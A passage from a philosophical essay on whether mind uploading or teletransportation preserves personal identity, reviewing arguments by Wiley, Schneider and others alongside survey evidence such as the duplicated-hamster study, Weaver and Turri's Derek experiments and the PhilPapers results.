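Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, defends the same view for Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes research into whole brain emulation. He objects to the common argument that if you are scanned while awake, you will go on looking out of your own eyes, so the upload must be somebody else. He points out that this already uses "you" to mean the person with the old body. He says we can conclude only that the person with the old body will feel that the procedure failed and the upload will feel that it worked. He compares the procedure to cell division, which doesn't leave one cell as the original and the other as a copy.

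Wiley also argues that staying the same person cannot depend on a continuous sense of place. Parents move sleeping children from the car to the bed, and a virtual reality headset can make people feel that they are in another body, but nobody thinks a new person has appeared. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on how things feel from inside, but it doesn't support U's claim to be the original, because the child and the headset user keep their own brains throughout, while U does not have Ruth's brain.

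Schneider thinks that an upload would be only a copy, partly because, as she and Corabi argue, a person cannot jump from one place to another. In *Artificial You* (2019), she adds that a mind cannot be a program, because programs are abstract, like equations. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in *Mind Uploading: A Philosophical Counter-Analysis* (2014), doubts that a computer could have a mind. He thinks that even if it could, having your brain destroyed to upload it would be suicide.

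Hopkins, who objected to Walker that exact similarity is not identity, argues that believers in uploading have brought back the soul without noticing. They say that a mind moves from a brain to a computer, but physically, somebody only measures one object and builds another. The physicist Mark Gubrud, who quotes Hopkins's abstract in The New Atlantis, says that writers on uploading always need a word such as "pattern" or "essence" for the thing that is supposed to travel. Gubrud reports that Hopkins would love to be uploaded, so distaste for the idea does not explain Hopkins's conclusion.

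This is a fair criticism of people who talk about transferring a mind, such as Kurzweil. It has less force against Parfit, who doesn't think anything travels to Mars. One can deny that relation R is what matters without accusing him of believing in souls.

Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, considers several accounts of what an uploaded person might be, including a soul, a physical part of a computer, a pattern and a simulated object, and finds problems with each. He also doubts that uploading could move someone into a computer, whatever we are now. Most of the views discussed so far support that doubt. If we are animals or brains, we stay where we are. If we are souls, nothing about copying a brain explains why the soul would follow. If we are patterns, the pattern may exist in both places, but it has not moved. Someone who believes that there are no selves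 could say that nobody moves into the computer, but on that view nobody persists from one day to the next either.

### What better scans could settle

Better images could show whether anyone can trace the wiring of a human brain preserved within 12 minutes of death. Researchers could also use emulation to test whether preserved structure holds memories. They could train some mice to run a maze, preserve and emulate their brains, and put the emulations in a simulated copy of the maze. They would do the same with the brains of untrained mice. If only the emulations of trained mice knew the way, the scans must have captured the memory, and the researchers would have recovered it without copying any quantum states. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the images might be too coarse or the model of the neurons might be wrong.

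Such a test would not show that an emulated mouse experienced anything, since functionalists and their critics can agree about how it behaves.

A better scan could not settle the dispute between Hayworth and Schneider. If the procedure worked perfectly, a woman in a simulated room would remember Ruth's breakfast, ask after her friends and say that she is Ruth. Hayworth and Schneider would both have predicted this. A more detailed scan would make the woman more like Ruth, but Schneider's objection does not depend on any difference between them. Test results could change Hayworth's mind more easily than Schneider's. If the scans did not preserve memories, Hayworth would have to accept that Ruth had not survived, at least by this method.

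Patients may have to decide long before anyone has run these tests. The doctors in Germany told their patient that the consequences of mapping a brain's structure were unforeseeable, and that the idea of one day reading out her memories or restoring her brain's function was speculation. She chose preservation. If Schneider is right, a dying patient who makes that choice gains no life, but she loses none unless she dies sooner to meet the 12-minute limit. A healthy person who had her brain destroyed for a scan could lose decades of life.

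## What people say when a mind is copied

When the facts don't settle a dispute, such as the one between Hayworth and Schneider, philosophers often appeal to their intuitions about a case. Several arguments about Ruth rely on such intuitions, for instance that a harmless scan can't have killed her. Researchers have asked children, members of the public, philosophers and people who preserve brains what they think happens when somebody is copied.

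### The duplicated hamster

The psychologist Bruce Hood took the idea for an experiment from *The Prestige*, a novel in which a machine can duplicate a magician. Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom tested children aged five and six in *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* (2012). Hood describes the machine in HuffPost as two metal boxes covered in dials, lights and switches. The experimenter showed the child that both boxes were empty, shut a toy in one and switched the machine on. After a few seconds the other box buzzed, and the experimenter opened both to show an identical toy in each. The children said, without prompting, that the machine had copied the toy.

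Then the experimenter brought out a live hamster and told the child that it had a marble in its stomach, a blue heart and a broken back tooth, none of which anyone could see. The experimenter also gave the hamster three things to remember, by whispering the child's name in its ear, showing it a picture the child had just drawn, and asking the child to tickle it. The hamster went into the machine, and soon there was a hamster in each box. The two hamsters came from the same litter. The child then had to say whether each hamster had the marble, the blue heart and the broken tooth, and whether it remembered the name, the picture and the tickling.

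About a third of the children said the machine had failed and the second hamster had none of these properties. The rest thought the machine had copied something, more often the hamster's body than its memories. According to Scientific American's *Children's Intuitions on Mind-Body Dualism Emerge Early*, about half the children doubted that the second hamster shared the first one's memories. The figure was about 70 per cent when the experimenters introduced the original by name, as Dax.

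When the machine seemed to duplicate a digital camera, the children were more willing to believe that the second camera held the events the first had recorded than that the second hamster remembered being tickled. This suggests they weren't just reasoning that nobody had tickled the second hamster. Hood concludes that children think of minds as separate from bodies before anyone teaches them to. But they may instead know that a camera keeps its pictures inside it without knowing that a hamster keeps its memories in its brain. They would then give the same answers without having any view about souls.

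The effect of the name on the children's judgements is harder to justify, because a duplicating machine would copy the same things whether or not the hamster was called Dax.

### Derek on two planets

The children had to say what the second hamster was like, not whether it was the first. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri asked adults about identity. They tested whether people follow what they call the one-person-one-place rule, that nobody can be in two places at once. Many philosophers assume this rule is part of our idea of a person, which is why they think branching is a problem. Weaver and Turri ran six online experiments with 656 people in the United States.

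In the first story, set in 2450, Derek is on Earth and misses his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars. He enters a "Quantum Teletransporter", which scans him and sends the information to both planets. A figure steps out in each woman's apartment, and she hugs it happily. Derek's house on Earth is now empty. Participants had to say whether Derek had hugged his wife, his mother, both or neither, with any other hug attributed to "someone else". Seventy per cent said he had hugged both. A second group read a story in which Derek went only to Venus while a delivery person visited his mother, and 86 per cent said he had hugged only his wife.

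In the second experiment, surgeons put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies. In the other experiments, he needs to collect a shirt from Venus and trousers from Mars or, in one version, his infant daughter and son. The table shows the answers to the stories in which Derek goes to two places.

| Experiment | People | Derek did both things | Derek was in both places | Agreed it was the same person |
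|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hugs on two planets | 50 | 70% | 56% | 70% |
| 2. Half a brain in each body | 51 | 73% | 51% | 69% |
| 3. Fetching clothes or children | 101 | 78% | 81% | not asked |
| 4. Staying a second, an hour or a week | 154 | 80% | 77% | 82% |
| 5. Gaining or losing weight while away | 100 | 77% | 88% | 78% |
| 6. Short version with exact times | 48 | 70% | 79% | 88% |

Weaver and Turri conclude that ordinary judgements about personal identity do not follow the rule. Their results are consistent, but some of the stories make it easy to count only one Derek. In experiments 3 to 6, both men step back into the machine and a single man comes out on Earth, holding the shirt in one hand and the trousers in the other. In his physics exam thought experiment, Parfit gave the reunion of his mind as one reason for counting one person. Only the first two experiments leave two men living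 apart, and in those barely half the participants said Derek was in both places.

None of the stories leaves the original alive, so they don't test the Branch-Line Case, in which Parfit thought the replica was clearly somebody else. The answer choices may also have made people more likely to pick Derek. Anyone who believed that two new men had hugged the women could only answer that "someone else" hugged both, which is an odd way to describe men who remember being Derek. Some participants were probably not reading closely. In the control story for experiment 6, a maid fetches the trousers from Mars, yet ten of the 52 participants said that Derek had been there.

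In one version of experiment 5, the man on Venus gains five pounds while the man on Mars loses five. If they are numerically identical, one man has two different weights at the same time. The participants may not have noticed this. They may have thought that a person can weigh more on Venus than on Mars, just as one road can be wide in one town and narrow in the next. Or they may have meant "same person" in the way we say that two neighbours who own the same model of Honda have the "same car". Philosophers can no longer assume that most people find branching absurd, but they can still ask how the dying man on Earth could be the healthy man on Mars.

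### What philosophers say

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked professional philosophers similar questions without telling them a story. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists them as "Teletransporter (new matter): death or survival?" and "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" The organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey. About 1,575 answered the teletransporter question. The organisers asked a random sixth of the participants the uploading question and let the rest choose whether to answer it. In total, about 1,015 did, and the random sixth answered much as the whole group did.

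| Question and group | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading, everyone, 2020 | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Teletransporter, everyone, 2020 | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Teletransporter, 99 selected departments, 2009 | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Teletransporter, 100 comparable departments, 2020 | 36.0% | 34.3% | 29.7% |
| Teletransporter, people who answered twice, 2009 | 39.5% | 32.9% | 27.6% |
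| Teletransporter, the same people, 2020 | 35.9% | 33.8% | 30.3% |

The last four rows count people who skipped the question under "other", so they are comparable only with one another. The 2009 survey had no question about uploading. Opinion on the teletransporter hardly changed in eleven years. In the comparable departments, "death" rose about three points and "survival" stayed level. Philosophers who answered both surveys moved slightly away from "survival".

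Philosophers' answers do not follow directly from their theories of identity. In the 2020 survey, 705 philosophers accepted or leaned toward a psychological view, but only 555 philosophers said that the traveller survives. At least 150 of the 705 therefore did not, perhaps because they doubt that a scanner is the right sort of cause of psychological continuity.

More philosophers chose "death" for uploading than for the teletransporter, although answers to the two questions were correlated. Some may think that an emulation would have no experiences, and so that Ruth could not survive as one. Only a third of those who answered a question about consciousness favoured functionalism, and 39 per cent accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious. The survey results do not distinguish doubt that the upload would be conscious from doubt that it would be the same person.

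The public and philosophers seem to disagree about whether a person survives teletransportation. When Derek travelled only to Venus, 86 per cent of Weaver and Turri's participants said that he had hugged his wife, which implies that he survived the trip. Only 35 per cent of philosophers said that a person would survive. Philosophers have thought longer about such cases, but they also answered a different question. Weaver and Turri's story calls the machine's user Derek, gives him a wife who recognises him and never mentions dying, whereas the philosophers' survey offered "death" as one of two answers.

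### People who preserve brains

McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, questioned people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them. One of the researchers is the Michael Cerullo who defends branching identity. They invited 46 people and 22 replied. The question was whether whole brain emulation, done as well as possible, would be a way of reviving the respondent:

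- Thirteen mostly or fully expected it to be revival, with continuity of experience.
- Three leaned that way.
- One was unsure.
- One leaned against.
- Four mostly or fully expected that it would not be revival.

At least 73 per cent leaned toward revival and 23 per cent leaned against it. The researchers found the practitioners through colleagues and a biostasis conference, and they acknowledge that people who choose such work, and sometimes earn their living from it, are likely to be optimists. Several of the researchers run or work for organisations that preserve people. The practitioners were also optimistic about the technology. On average, they gave a 62 per cent chance that emulation will ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025, whereas neuroscientists gave a median of about 40 per cent for reproducing the memories of a perfectly preserved animal. An earlier survey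 that McKenzie and colleagues cite found that even among people interested in cryonics, only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

Respondents who did not want biostasis for themselves also had to imagine the answer of somebody who had signed up, so some of the thirteen may have been reporting another person's opinion. Every answer on the list tied revival to continuity of experience. Somebody who agreed with Parfit might think that the stream of experience ends but everything worth having is preserved, and no answer fits that view.

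One respondent remarked that "identity is as identity does". A faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would be enthusiastic too, and an emulation of a sceptic would be unhappy to learn what it was. If so, even interviewing uploaded people would mostly reveal the opinions they held before the scan.

*Our Futures in Mind Uploading* describes a public survey and a website that tells the stories of two fictional uploaded characters. Awareness of mind uploading had barely changed over a few years, but people viewed it more favourably, and more said they would upload if their body were dying. That doesn't mean they expect to survive it. A dying person might reasonably take a one in ten chance of survival, and someone who had just read about two characters living as uploads might think the chance was higher.

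For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 51 experts estimated what share of citizens, ten years after the first digital mind existed, would believe that such minds were real. Their median estimate was 60 per cent. The question was about computer systems with experiences in general, but the experts' reasons also apply to uploaded people. They expected people to believe in digital minds partly because the systems would behave like humans and people would become attached to them. A computer that talked like someone's late mother would give her family both reasons to believe it had experiences, whether or not it did.

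### Fear of the unknown

Walker reports that, in what he calls an extremely limited survey, most of the students and friends he asked would refuse to enter Parfit's teletransporter, usually because they think it would be suicide. He suggests that they are merely afraid of something unfamiliar, although their refusals seem to show that they believe they cannot survive without their bodies. To remove the fear, he describes a replacement that has already happened.

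Suppose scientists discover tiny machines that scan every sleeping person, destroy the body and put an exact replica in its place. Aliens left the machines to protect us from radiation that would otherwise kill us within three days. If a person lasts only as long as her body, you came into existence last night. Walker thinks most people would instead conclude that they had been alive for years, and would carry on as before.

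He is probably right that they would carry on. But they would have little choice, because switching off the machines would kill everybody, and people can stay in their jobs and marriages without deciding what they are. Someone might calmly accept that she had survived ten thousand replacements and still feel uneasy about going to sleep that night. It isn't obvious that the calm reaction is more reliable than the uneasy one.

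If fear of the unknown explains the refusals, people who are used to the idea should object less. Neuroscience News' *Sci-Fi Fans Enthusiastic For Digitizing the Brain* gives some support for this, reporting that people with more exposure to science fiction viewed uploading more positively, though perhaps people who like such ideas read more science fiction. The explanation fits philosophers less well, because more of them chose "death" than "survival" even though the teletransporter is a standard example in their field and the survey did not ask them to step into it.

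### How much a reaction is worth

Critics of thought experiments doubt that reactions to imaginary cases can show what persons are. As Weaver and Turri put the objection, we learn what makes a heart a heart from anatomy and what makes a wolf a wolf from biology, so persons should be no different. Parfit replied that he wanted to know what we believe about such cases because our beliefs show which criteria we use. In the 2020 survey, about half of philosophers counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful or important methods, and 29 per cent rejected it.

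Reactions deserve some weight because everyone relies on them. Bostrom does when he argues from torture to Duplication, and Olson does in his story about the kidnappers. Some questions about copies also depend partly on what people will accept. If Ruth's duplicate claimed half her house, a court would have to decide what the duplicate was owed, and it would matter how Ruth's neighbours and family regarded her.

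Some reactions are better evidence about copying than others. Weaver and Turri's participants gave much the same answers whether Derek was away for a second or a week, so their answers probably reflect a settled way of thinking about the story. The children's answers about the hamster changed when it had a name, so they are weaker evidence.

Even a settled reaction to a copying case can be wrong. We trust an experienced doctor's hunches because she has often found out later whether they were right, but nobody has ever found out whether a hunch about a copied person was right. We learned to recognise people in a world where a person's body, memories and stream of experience stay together, so we never needed to learn which of them matters when they are separated.

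None of these surveys asked how many minds there are after one is copied, and a poll could not settle that question. *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* appeals to a "very strong intuition" that if the universe contained one conscious mind and we duplicated it far away, there would be exactly two. Many people would probably agree, but Zuboff would not. In the 2020 survey, 65 per cent of philosophers accepted that some fish are conscious and 15 per cent rejected it, but those figures have no effect on what a fish feels. Nor would a poll affect whether two matching Ruths have one headache or two.
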